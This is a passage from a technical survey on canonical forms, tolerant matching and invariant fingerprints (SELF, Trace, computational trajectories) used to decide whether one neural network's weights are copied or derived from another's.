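Another way out is to use local rules, which give a continuous canonical form for only some of the weights. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) describes where this is possible for a one-layer network. It calls a setting of the weights regular if, to first order, reorderings and rescalings are the only small changes that leave the function the same. Near a regular setting, the orbits form a smooth space, so representatives can be chosen continuously. The regular set excludes much the same redundant neurons as the previous section described.

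*On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) similarly sorts each layer's neurons by bias and defines its canonical form only outside an exclusion set. For the remaining weights, the neurons change order only where their biases do.

Another local rule matches each neuron to the nearest one in a reference model, much as De Sousa Trias and colleagues did with cosine similarity, and it tolerates much larger disturbances. If δ is the smallest distance between two reference neurons and every neuron moves by less than δ/2, each stays closest to its own counterpart. Unrelated neurons with thousands of weights are about 1.4 apart after normalization, so each can move by about 0.7 and still be matched correctly. Sorting the layer of 4,096 neurons described earlier is guaranteed to give the same order only if the keys move by less than about 0.00000001.

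A similar rule works for heads. The checker first makes the weights as small as possible, which leaves only a rotation or reflection undetermined, and then chooses the one that brings the head closest to the reference. Near a reference of full rank, this choice is unique and continuous even if singular values repeat. But neither rule covers all weights, and models aligned to different references are not comparable.

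### Averaging over several candidate forms

A rule can also keep several candidate forms and let each one fade out before it becomes ambiguous. Dym and colleagues call this a weighted frame. For n distinct points in d dimensions, it works as follows:

1. Choose a fixed list of directions a₁, a₂, … in the d-dimensional space.
2. For each direction aᵢ, compute the product aᵢ·x for every point x and sort the points by it. This gives one candidate order per direction.
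3. Give each candidate a share proportional to the smallest gap between two of its products, so that all the shares add up to 1.
4. Compute the desired score from every candidate and average the scores, weighted by share.

Two points can change places in a candidate only when their products are equal, and the candidate's share is then zero, so the average is continuous. In the two-neuron example, we can use the horizontal and vertical axes as directions. The horizontal order starts with the whole share, which falls to 50% after 45 degrees and 1.7% after 89 degrees. At 90 degrees, the two neurons swap in the horizontal order, but the average does not jump because that order's share is zero.

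The list needs enough directions that at least one of them separates all the points. Dym and colleagues give the required number as n(d − 1) in their theorem and as (n − 1)d in their summary table, which is correct. For three points in the plane, the theorem's formula gives three directions. These are too few because some triangle has one side perpendicular to each direction, so every direction projects two of its corners to the same value. Four directions are enough because each side can be perpendicular to only one of them.

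Giving candidates unequal shares in the average greatly reduces the number needed for continuity. With equal shares, only an average over all n! orders would be continuous, and for rotations in the plane, no finite number of candidates would work.

Even with shares, neural networks need a very large number of candidate orders. For 4,096 neurons with 8,192 weights each, (n − 1)d is about 34 million. The list of directions also fails where two neurons are identical. Using every possible direction, and giving each order a share equal to the fraction of directions that produce it, avoids this failure. Dym and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of candidates for any weighted frame that covers all weights, which is about 17 million for this layer. For orthogonal matrices, their construction needs up to 2n(n − 1)⋯(n − d + 2) candidates, or about 10⁴⁹⁷ for the 8,192 rows of a head in 128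 dimensions. They don't know whether far fewer would be enough.

A program can instead draw a few candidates at random. Dym and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits from MNIST, each converted to 100 points in the plane, listed in random order. An ordinary network classified 25.5% correctly without sorting and 85.6% after sorting the points from left to right. With weighted frames that cover all point clouds, accuracy was 74.2% with one random candidate per test image, 85.9% with five and 88.7% with 25. Averaging over several candidates was therefore only slightly better than sorting in this two-dimensional test.

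A weighted frame also does not give the checker a single set of weights. In the two-neuron example, averaging the candidate weights at 45 degrees returns the original layer, because both directions give the same order. At 135 degrees, the two orders are opposite and have equal shares, so the average has two identical neurons at (2, 2) and computes a different function. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) describes weighted canonicalization, a related method that assigns each input a probability distribution over its orbit. A checker would have to compare two such distributions, or scores averaged over them.

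### Lexicographic and Hilbert order

Even if every rule is discontinuous, some may jump less badly than others. Sverdlov and colleagues compare rules by the covering number of the canonical forms they produce, which is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover the set. A good rule should need few balls, because it should place inputs with nearly the same orbit close together. Sverdlov and colleagues prove that this number always lies between the covering numbers of the orbits and the original inputs.

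They first study lexicographic sorting of n points whose d coordinates lie between 0 and 1, measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. If all the points have the same first coordinate, tiny changes to it can put them in any order. The sorted forms therefore come arbitrarily close to every arrangement with equal first coordinates, and covering them takes at least

(1/(2ε))^((d−1)n+1)

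balls when 1/(2ε) is a whole number of at least 2. This grows exponentially with n. Similar ties could occur in a real layer. If the first input is a pixel that is black in every training image, weight decay pushes its weight towards zero in every neuron.

Sverdlov and colleagues compare this with sorting along a Hilbert curve, a line that winds through the whole square or cube. It divides the cube into smaller cubes, visits them in turn, and does the same inside each one. Points that are close along the curve are also close in space. For fixed ε and d, the covering number of this order grows at most polynomially with n. The table gives approximate values calculated from their formulas for points in the plane, with ε = 0.1 and a very fine curve.

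| | 100 points | 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted points | 10¹⁴⁰ | 10¹³⁹⁸ |
| Lexicographic order, at least | 10⁷¹ | 10⁷⁰⁰ |
| Hilbert order, at most | 10¹³⁵ | 10⁵³⁵ |
| Orbits, at most | 10²⁵ | 10⁴⁸ |

The formulas guarantee an advantage for Hilbert order only above roughly 580 points, though it may be better for fewer points as well.

Hilbert order is still discontinuous, as the theorem implies. Points that are close along the curve are close in space, but points that are close in space can be far apart along the curve. Suppose the curve visits the four quarters of a square in the order lower left, upper left, upper right, lower right. A point at (0.499, 0.1) comes before one at (0.3, 0.9). If the first point moves to (0.501, 0.1), it enters the last quarter and the two points swap places in the order, so the canonical form jumps by about 1.2.

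In tests on ModelNet40, a dataset of 3D shapes in 40 classes, an ordinary network classified 44.1% of the shapes correctly without sorting, 69.2% with lexicographic order and 74.2% with Hilbert order. A network whose output by design does not depend on order reached 75.5%. With only 1,230 training shapes, lexicographic order gave 50.4% and Hilbert order 60.1%.

These results are for points with three coordinates and may not carry over to neurons. The degree of the polynomial bound is about half of (4/ε)ᵈ, where d is the number of weights per neuron, so it grows exponentially with d. With 8,192 weights and ε = 0.1, the degree has more than 13,000 digits, which makes the bound useless. Sverdlov and colleagues used a lexicographic key for network weights and did not test Hilbert order on them.

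Covering numbers may also be a poor measure for wide layers. Sorting n neurons can reduce the covering number by a factor of at most n!, which has about 13,000 digits when n = 4,096. If each neuron has 8,192 weights between 0 and 1, the covering number of the unsorted weights at ε = 0.1 has about 23 million digits, so even a perfect rule would remove less than 0.1% of those digits.

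## Comparing two models when exact matching fails

Every canonical form is discontinuous somewhere, so a slightly altered copy of a model can get a very different canonical form from the original. To recognise the copy, a checker has to tolerate some difference. The size of that tolerance depends on how much ordinary handling changes a model's weights and how far apart unrelated models are.

### How large the disturbances are

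Rounding error from a function-preserving change is the mildest disturbance. *Same Function, Different Gradients* rescaled paired attention matrices by factors between 0.125 and 10 in 32-bit arithmetic and measured the change in the logits, the scores a model gives to classes or next tokens before the softmax. The largest change was about 0.00002 for text and image classifiers, 0.0001 for the language model GPT-2 large and 0.0065 for GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 large was the only audited model whose predictions changed, and only for 0.05% of the tokens tested in one layer. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) mixed the query and key columns of every head in the first eight layers of OPT-1.3B with random invertible matrices, which changed the logits by at most 0.0003.

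Those experiments measured outputs. The change in the weights follows from the number format. A 32-bit number carries a typical relative rounding error of about 0.0000025%. Many language models come in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits, and rescaling such a model and saving it again changes a typical weight by 0.2%. (Rescaling by a power of two changes nothing, because it only alters the exponent.)

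Quantization to 8 or 4 bits moves weights much further. Suppose a quantizer spaces its levels evenly between the largest positive and negative weight of a row. In a row of 4,096 normally distributed weights, the largest is about 3.8 standard deviations from zero, so the 255 steps of an 8-bit format are each 0.03 standard deviations wide. The error is about 0.9% of the standard deviation. With the 15 steps of a 4-bit format, it is about 15%. A single outlying weight widens the steps and increases both errors.

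Zhang and colleagues report cosine similarities from earlier work between all the weights of Llama-2-7B and those of models fine-tuned from it. If two weight vectors have the same length and cosine similarity c, the relative distance between them is √(2 − 2c). A finance model trained on 5 million further tokens has a similarity of 0.9979, so its weights moved by about 6.5%. Vicuna-1.5, trained on 370 million tokens, has a similarity of 0.9985, or about 5.5%.

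| Disturbance | Relative change in the weights | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling in 32 bits | 0.0000025% | Calculated from the format |
| Rescaling, then saving in bfloat16 | 0.2% | Calculated from the format |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 0.9% | Calculated for normal weights |
| Averaging a model with others of the same origin | 4–5% | Cosine similarity |
| Fine-tuning on 5 to 370 million tokens | 5.5–6.5% | Cosine similarity |
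| Quantization to 4 bits | 15% | Calculated for normal weights |
| Setting individual weights to zero | 27–29% | Cosine similarity |

One value in the same list of cosine similarities is probably misleading. WizardMath, trained on 1.8 billion further tokens, has a similarity of only 0.025 to Llama-2-7B, but a second score, which reordering and mixing do not change, is 0.9994 for the same pair. Training probably did not turn the weights by nearly 90 degrees. More likely, the weights no longer line up. This can happen when all weights are joined into one long list, because adding a few words to the vocabulary shifts the positions of the weights that follow. Zhang and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

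Longer training moves weights much further. Zhang and colleagues compared the query and key matrices of Llama-2-7B with those of its chat version and of CodeLlama, which was trained on 500 billion more tokens. In each of the first eight layers, the change, measured by the spectral norm, was 12 to 20 times as large in CodeLlama as in the chat version. The scales of paired matrices seem steadier. *Same Function, Different Gradients* fine-tuned a small language model for three passes through a dataset, and the typical ratio between the norms of paired matrices stayed the same to three decimals. Fine-tuning should therefore change the order of neurons sooner than their scales.

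### Why hashing a canonical form fails

Every disturbance in the table changes at least one digit of the canonical form, and changing even one digit makes the hash look unrelated to the original.

Rounding the canonical form before hashing it does not reliably solve this. Rounding divides the number line into bins, and even a tiny error can push a number near the edge of a bin into the next one. If a number lies at a random place in a bin of width w and moves by e, it crosses an edge with probability e/w. For N numbers, the expected count of crossings is N·e/w, and a single crossing changes the hash.

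The four attention matrices of a layer with 4,096-entry token vectors have 67 million weights. If a copy differs from the original by 0.0000001 standard deviations per weight, about the best that 32-bit arithmetic allows, then about 670 weights change bins when the bins are 0.01 standard deviations wide. Bins one full standard deviation wide discard most of the detail in the matrices, yet about 7 weights still change bins, and the hashes match only about once in 800 attempts.

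Using two grids of bins, offset by half a bin, helps with a single number because the number is well away from an edge in at least one grid. With millions of numbers, each grid has some near its edges.

A hash is more likely to stay the same if it covers fewer weights. If a checker hashes each neuron separately, with 8,192 weights per neuron and bins of 0.1 standard deviations, 99% of the neurons keep their hash. The checker can then count the hashes two layers share without sorting the neurons. This test works for copies that someone has only reordered and rescaled in 32 bits, but it fails at 8 bits, where about 600 of the 8,192 weights in every neuron change bins.

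### A tolerant match

Approximate matching needs a distance that stays small between a model and its perturbed copies, and a threshold below which two models count as a match. The procedure below combines the gap conditions from the earlier sections.

1. Estimate the disturbance. Put the reference model through the handling that the suspect model may have had, for example by quantizing it to the suspect's number of bits, and record how far its sort keys and query-key products move. Let D be the largest movement of each kind.
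2. Put both models in standard form and compute all gaps between neighbouring sort keys and between neighbouring singular values.
3. Make a cut wherever the gap is large enough in both models, which means more than 2D for sort keys and more than 2D/t for singular values, where t is the movement of directions that the checker accepts. Neurons and directions between two cuts form a group.
4. Compare neurons and directions that stand alone entry by entry. For a group of neurons, find the pairing between the two models with the smallest total distance. For a group of singular directions, compare the part of the product that the group contributes.
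5. Add up the squared differences, take the square root and compare the result with a threshold.

Step 1 is the weakest because, although the size of quantization changes is known, the checker can't know in advance how much fine-tuning a suspect model has had. The checker can estimate D from known descendants of the reference model or of similar models. If D is too small, true copies fail the test because neurons change places across a cut. If D is too large, most neurons fall into one group, which takes more computing time and slightly lowers the distance to unrelated models.

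The threshold should come from pairs of models known to be unrelated. The checker computes the same distance for many such pairs, with the same rules for cuts and groups, and sets the threshold below the smallest result. Using the same rules is important because searching for the best pairing makes unrelated models look closer too. For neurons with 4,096 weights, picking the most similar of a few thousand candidates shortens the distance by about 3%, and the effect is larger for neurons with fewer weights.

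If none of n independent pairs of unrelated models falls below the threshold, the checker can be 95% confident that the false match rate is below about 3/n. Pairs that share a model are not independent, though, so the 190 pairs from twenty models give evidence closer to that of twenty independent draws. The estimate also depends on which pairs are treated as unrelated. For example, the image classifiers of Cretu and colleagues were much closer together when they shared starting weights. A checker who wants to count such networks as separate models needs to include pairs of them in the set.

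### The procedure on a small model

The model in this invented example has one attention head and a ReLU layer with two inputs, four neurons, two outputs and no biases. The table shows the layer after normalizing and sorting by outgoing length, with each neuron written as (incoming weights); (outgoing weights). The copy comes from a file that someone reordered, rescaled and rounded. The last column shows an unrelated network.

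| Rank | Original | Copy | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8); (6, 8) | (0.61, 0.79); (5.97, 8.06) | (0.8, −0.6); (7, −6) |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8); (−4, 3.02) | (0.79, −0.61); (3.02, 4.03) | (−0.6, −0.8); (4, 4) |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6); (3, 4) | (−0.60, 0.80); (−3.98, 3.01) | (0.6, 0.8); (5, −2) |
| 4 | (−0.8, −0.6); (0, 2) | (−0.81, −0.59); (0.03, 1.98) | (−0.8, 0.6); (−1, 2) |

None of the copy's sixteen numbers exactly matches the original's, while three of the unrelated network's numbers do by coincidence. Rounding to one decimal makes the neuron at rank 4 match, but not the one at rank 1, where 8.06 becomes 8.1 and 8 stays 8. Rounding to whole numbers makes rank 1 match too, but ranks 2 and 3 still differ.

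The entry-by-entry distance from the original is 10.4 for the copy and 17.6 for the unrelated network. The copy's distance is large compared with the norm of all the original's weights, 12.6, so it does not suggest copying. Nearly all of that distance comes from the neurons at ranks 2 and 3, whose sort keys in the original are 5.01 and 5.00. Rounding reversed their order.

For the grouped comparison, suppose the checker has rounded the original in the same way and found that keys move by up to D = 0.05. Gaps below 2D = 0.1 are too small to guarantee the order. The original has gaps of 4.99, 0.01 and 3.00, and the copy has 4.99, 0.05 and 3.01, so the neurons ranked 2 and 3 form a group and each other neuron is its own group. Pairing the two grouped neurons in sorted order gives a squared distance of 107.8, and pairing them in reverse order gives 0.002. With the better pairing, the distance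 between the whole layers is 0.09. For the unrelated network it remains 17.6, because neither pairing brings its neurons close.

The attention head shows the same pattern. The original's query-key product is diagonal, with entries 4, 1.01 and 1. In the copy, the diagonal entries are 4.01, 1.00 and 1.01, and the two entries that connect the second and third coordinates are 0.01. No entry has changed by more than 0.01, but the second singular direction has turned by 58 degrees, so the standard forms of W_Q and W_K are 2.8 apart, compared with their total length of 3.5.

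The disturbance of the product has size 0.014. With D = 0.015 and t = 0.1, the checker splits the singular values only at gaps above 0.3, so it groups 1.01 with 1 and leaves 4 on its own. The parts of the product then differ by 0.01 for the first direction and 0.02 for the group. The total difference is 0.02, for a product of size 4.2.

### When groups fill the layer

The example has one small group, but a wide layer under noise has few neurons outside groups. In the earlier layer of 4,096 neurons, the sort keys have standard deviation 0.1 and the noise is 0.0001. If D is three times the noise, only about 65 neurons have a gap above 2D on both sides, nearly all of them at the top and bottom of the order. About two thirds of the layer falls into a single group. Finding the best pairing inside that group takes almost as much work as matching the whole layer without sorting.

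When exact matching fails, the checker might as well align the two models directly. Neurons can be matched by cosine similarity, which found every neuron in most models even after quantization to 4 bits. Jiang and colleagues tested CANON's output by pairing each convolutional filter with the closest one in the clean model. Theus and colleagues match attention heads by their products and estimate a rotation of all the token vectors in closed form. None of these methods needs a canonical order, so near-ties between sort keys do not affect them.

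Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) report scores for an alignment method called AWM on whole language models in *Who Built This Model?*. AWM pairs up the layers of two models and compares their attention weights with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between 0 and 1 that does not change when the coordinates are reordered or rotated. AWM gave scores of at least 0.997 on 20 pairs in which one model descends from the other or both descend from one base, and at most 0.008 on 27 pairs of models from different developers. Of ten pairs from the same series but of different sizes, nine scored below 0.09, and the tenth, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8×7B, scored 0.67. Chen and colleagues count those two as separately trained. The score suggests that they may share more than a training recipe, but the study does not establish whether they do.

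On these pairs, any threshold between 0.7 and 0.99 separates copies and fine-tuned descendants from everything else. Comparing raw weights without alignment does much worse. In the list that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, cosine similarity is 0 for versions of Llama-2-7B with whole rows and columns removed, because the matrices no longer have the same shape.

Direct alignment needs both sets of weights at the same time and must be repeated for every pair. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so aligning one suspect model with 100,000 registered models means reading 1.4 petabytes. Legal or commercial restrictions may also make it impossible to bring both models to one place.

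### Fingerprints built on invariants

Comparing invariants avoids having to choose a representative. The checker computes a short list of invariants from each model, stores it, and later compares only the lists.

Zhang and colleagues compute two products, W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_Qᵀ W_K, from each layer's query and key matrices, which contain all of the layer's heads side by side. The singular values of the first product and the eigenvalues of the second stay the same when someone mixes columns or reorders the entries of the token vectors. For both scrambled copies of the 2 × 2 head from the section on attention heads, these eigenvalues are 97.6 and −25.6. The SELF fingerprint consists of the 256 largest values of each kind from each of the first eight layers, with each set of 256 scaled to length 1. This gives 4,096 numbers, whatever the size of the model. The distance between two models is the sum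 of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in their fingerprints.

Chen and colleagues use an even simpler list, which they call Trace. For each of seven kinds of weight matrix, they list the Frobenius norm in every layer of each model, stretch the shorter list if the models have different numbers of layers, and correlate the two lists. The score is the average of the seven correlations.

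These norms are invariant only if a disguise reorders or rotates. Multiplying W_Q by c and dividing W_K by c changes both norms, and a disguise could use a different c in every layer. Suppose the query norms in four layers are 10, 11, 12 and 13. Multiplying them by 1, 2, ½ and 1 gives 10, 22, 6 and 13, and the correlation with the original norms falls from 1 to −0.13. The checker can undo this disguise by putting the weights in a standard form before computing the score. Balancing the norms of each pair, as Kim does, is enough for this rescaling, and the full standard form also undoes a general mixing.

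Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, run the model instead of reading its weights. They feed it 200 private test prompts and record the token vector at the last position after every layer. For each prompt and layer, they note three numbers:

- the length of the change that the layer makes, divided by the length of the vector that enters it
- the difference between this ratio and that of the layer before
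- the distance between the current vector and the one at the start

After centring and scaling, the similarity between two models' lists is at most 1. All three numbers are lengths or ratios of lengths, so reordering or rotating the token vectors doesn't change them. Mixing the columns of a head or rescaling a neuron doesn't change the vectors themselves. Dead and duplicate neurons, which disrupt every comparison of neurons by their weights, don't change the vectors either. The stored list takes up less than 0.3 megabytes.

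### Test sets and error rates

The three fingerprints had different tests, so their error rates are not directly comparable.

| Fingerprint | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SELF (Zhang and colleagues) | 65 models descended from seven base models | 99.6% classified correctly; 97.9% of related models found at a false match rate of 1% |
| Trace (Chen and colleagues) | 27 pairs of independent origin, 10 from one series, 20 with a shared base, and a noisy copy of each | Shared base against same series: area under the ROC curve 1.000; same series against independent: 0.850 |
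| Trajectory (Tang and colleagues) | 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs from seven model families | All pairs classified correctly at a similarity of 0.5 |

Changes that preserve a model's function barely affect its SELF distance from the original. Reordering the token vectors of OPT-1.3B gives a distance of 0.005, and mixing the columns in all eight layers gives 0.026, both from rounding errors. Chat training of Llama-2-7B gives 0.8, and CodeLlama is 12.7 away. Among the related models whose distances Zhang and colleagues list, the furthest, at 23.3, is a version of Llama-2-7B pruned to 1.3 billion weights without further training. The closest unrelated model, Mistral-7B, is 34.5 away. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for relatedness at 24. SELF's main failure among the 65 benchmark models was dot-v2.7, a merged model with only a small share of TinyLlama in it, whose distance exceeded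 the threshold.

Singular values are so steady partly because they can change much less than Weyl's inequality, a worst-case bound, allows. In the first eight layers of CodeLlama and the chat model, the average change in the top 256 singular values was 40 to 240 times smaller than the bound.

Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of 24 because it gave the highest accuracy on the same 65 models for which they report 99.6%. Any threshold from 22 to 26 gives more than 99%, so the exact choice matters little, but the accuracy was not measured on new models. They also chose the layers and matrices that separated their models best. With the last eight layers instead of the first eight, or with value and output matrices instead of queries and keys, some unrelated models come closer than some related ones. The 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Llama-2-7B have exactly the same distance from the original,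 0.0156. Since 4-bit rounding errors are about 17 times as large as 8-bit ones, the program may not have read the quantized weights at all, which leaves SELF's tolerance of quantization in doubt.

Chen and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to every model and found most scores unchanged. But the score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B dropped from 0.62 to 0.03, and the score for Mistral-7B and Mixtral dropped from 0.87 to 0.43. It is unclear how fragile these scores are, because they give the noise's standard deviation as 0.0001 in one place and its variance as 0.0001 in another, and the second would make the noise 100 times as large. Scores for pairs with a shared base, which matter most for finding copies, barely moved.

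They also show that singular values miss differences caused by training. Trace scores for models with a shared base are all at least 0.997, whether the fine-tuning was light or heavy. A second score, based on the angles between the subspaces of the top 256 singular directions, separates these models. Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.976 against a version fine-tuned on a tenth of a small instruction dataset, and 0.889 against one fine-tuned on all of it. Qwen3-4B scores only 0.184 against its reasoning version. This score averages the three worst-aligned directions in the three worst layers. The cutoff at 256 directions is fixed in advance. Where the 256th and 257th singular values are nearly equal, the last direction can rotate almost freely, which may explain some of the low scores.

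For trajectories, the 672 unrelated pairs come from seven families, so they contain only 21 different combinations of families. The threshold of 0.5 is a convention from earlier work and was not fitted to these models, which makes the perfect score more convincing. Tang and colleagues compared their method with five others but not with SELF or Trace. Comparing raw weights by cosine similarity found 91.7% of the related pairs without a false match, but it could not handle the quantized models.

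Three methods that compare internal vectors found all related pairs but also judged most unrelated pairs to be related. One of them, REEF, uses CKA on the vectors that two models produce for the same inputs, and it judged every unrelated pair to be related. CKA is biased when there are few inputs and many dimensions. Tang and colleagues got a CKA score of 0.976 for two sets of 200 random vectors with 8,192 entries, while a corrected formula gave 0.001. The correction does not fix the method, because unrelated trained models still scored 0.69 on average.

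Zhang and colleagues also tested REEF on questions from the same collection, TruthfulQA, with 200 inputs and the same layer. Their unrelated models scored only 0.19 to 0.24 on these questions, but 0.6 to 0.68 on film reviews. The two groups thus got very different scores from nominally the same setup with different models, so details of the implementation or the choice of models must matter a great deal. Choosing the inputs is also a way to cheat with any fingerprint that runs the model. By searching for suitable inputs, Zhang and colleagues raised the similarity of two unrelated models under another method, HuRef, from 28% to 95%. Tang and colleagues keep their prompts secret from the model's user, but an accuser who picks the prompts could still choose favourable ones, so a neutral party would have to choose them.

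### What invariants lose

Weights that are equal up to a symmetry transformation always have equal invariants, but weights with equal invariants are not always equal up to a symmetry transformation. For example, a head with query-key product diag(2, 1) and a head with diag(1, 2) both have singular values and eigenvalues of 2 and 1, so they have the same SELF fingerprint. However, the first attends mostly along the first coordinate and the other mostly along the second. Rotating the products of a single layer in this way changes what the model computes but not its fingerprint.

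SELF also depends only on the sum of the query-key products of a layer's heads, so it does not reflect how the heads divide that sum. Scaling each set of 256 values to length 1 removes information about the strength of attention. SELF does not use the value and output matrices, the feedforward layers or anything after the eighth layer, so someone could train a trojan into the later layers and leave the distance at exactly 0.

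A small distance is therefore good evidence that one model descends from another, because the separately trained models that Zhang and colleagues list are all much further apart. But it is poor evidence that the two models compute the same function. Someone could also forge similarity, though when Zhang and colleagues tried to fine-tune Llama-2-7B towards the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, the model was ruined while still at a distance of 53 from its target. They did not test other methods.

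Trajectories reflect a model's function more closely, since they describe what the layers do to 200 inputs. But all six fine-tuned descendants of Llama-2-7B that Tang and colleagues tested had a similarity close to 1, including one trained on 700 billion more tokens, so the score does not distinguish an exact copy from a distant descendant.

### Searching a large registry

Invariants are most useful for searching a large registry, where aligning a suspect with every model would take the most computation. For 100,000 registered models, SELF fingerprints take up about 1.6 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers and the trajectory lists about 30 gigabytes, compared with 1.4 petabytes of weights. A checker can compare a suspect with the whole list in seconds. But at a false match rate of 1%, the search would return about 1,000 wrong candidates. The trajectories produced no false matches in 672 pairs, but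 that result is still compatible with a rate of up to 0.4%, or about 450 candidates. It therefore makes sense to search by invariants first and then align the suspect with the few candidates that remain.

A canonical form can shorten that second step. The full form has as many numbers as the model, but a checker can store only its stable parts, such as the leading singular directions whose gaps are far above the threshold. Two unrelated directions with 4,096 entries are nearly perpendicular, while a direction that a disturbance has turned by 30 degrees still has a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the original. A few dozen stored directions per model would therefore rule out most of the wrong candidates that share a spectrum with the suspect. If someone has reordered the coordinates of the token vectors, the checker has to restore a standard order first, and if someone has rotated them, the stored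 directions are useless. Leading directions of separately trained models may also resemble each other more than random ones do, so the cutoff for similarity also has to be set using unrelated models.

Two models can also be compared when nobody may hold both at once, using the parts that each owner computes alone. The owners agree on one rule, each puts their own model in standard form, and both give the checker the same few directions and groups. Alignment can't be split this way because it orders one model's neurons by comparing them with the other's.
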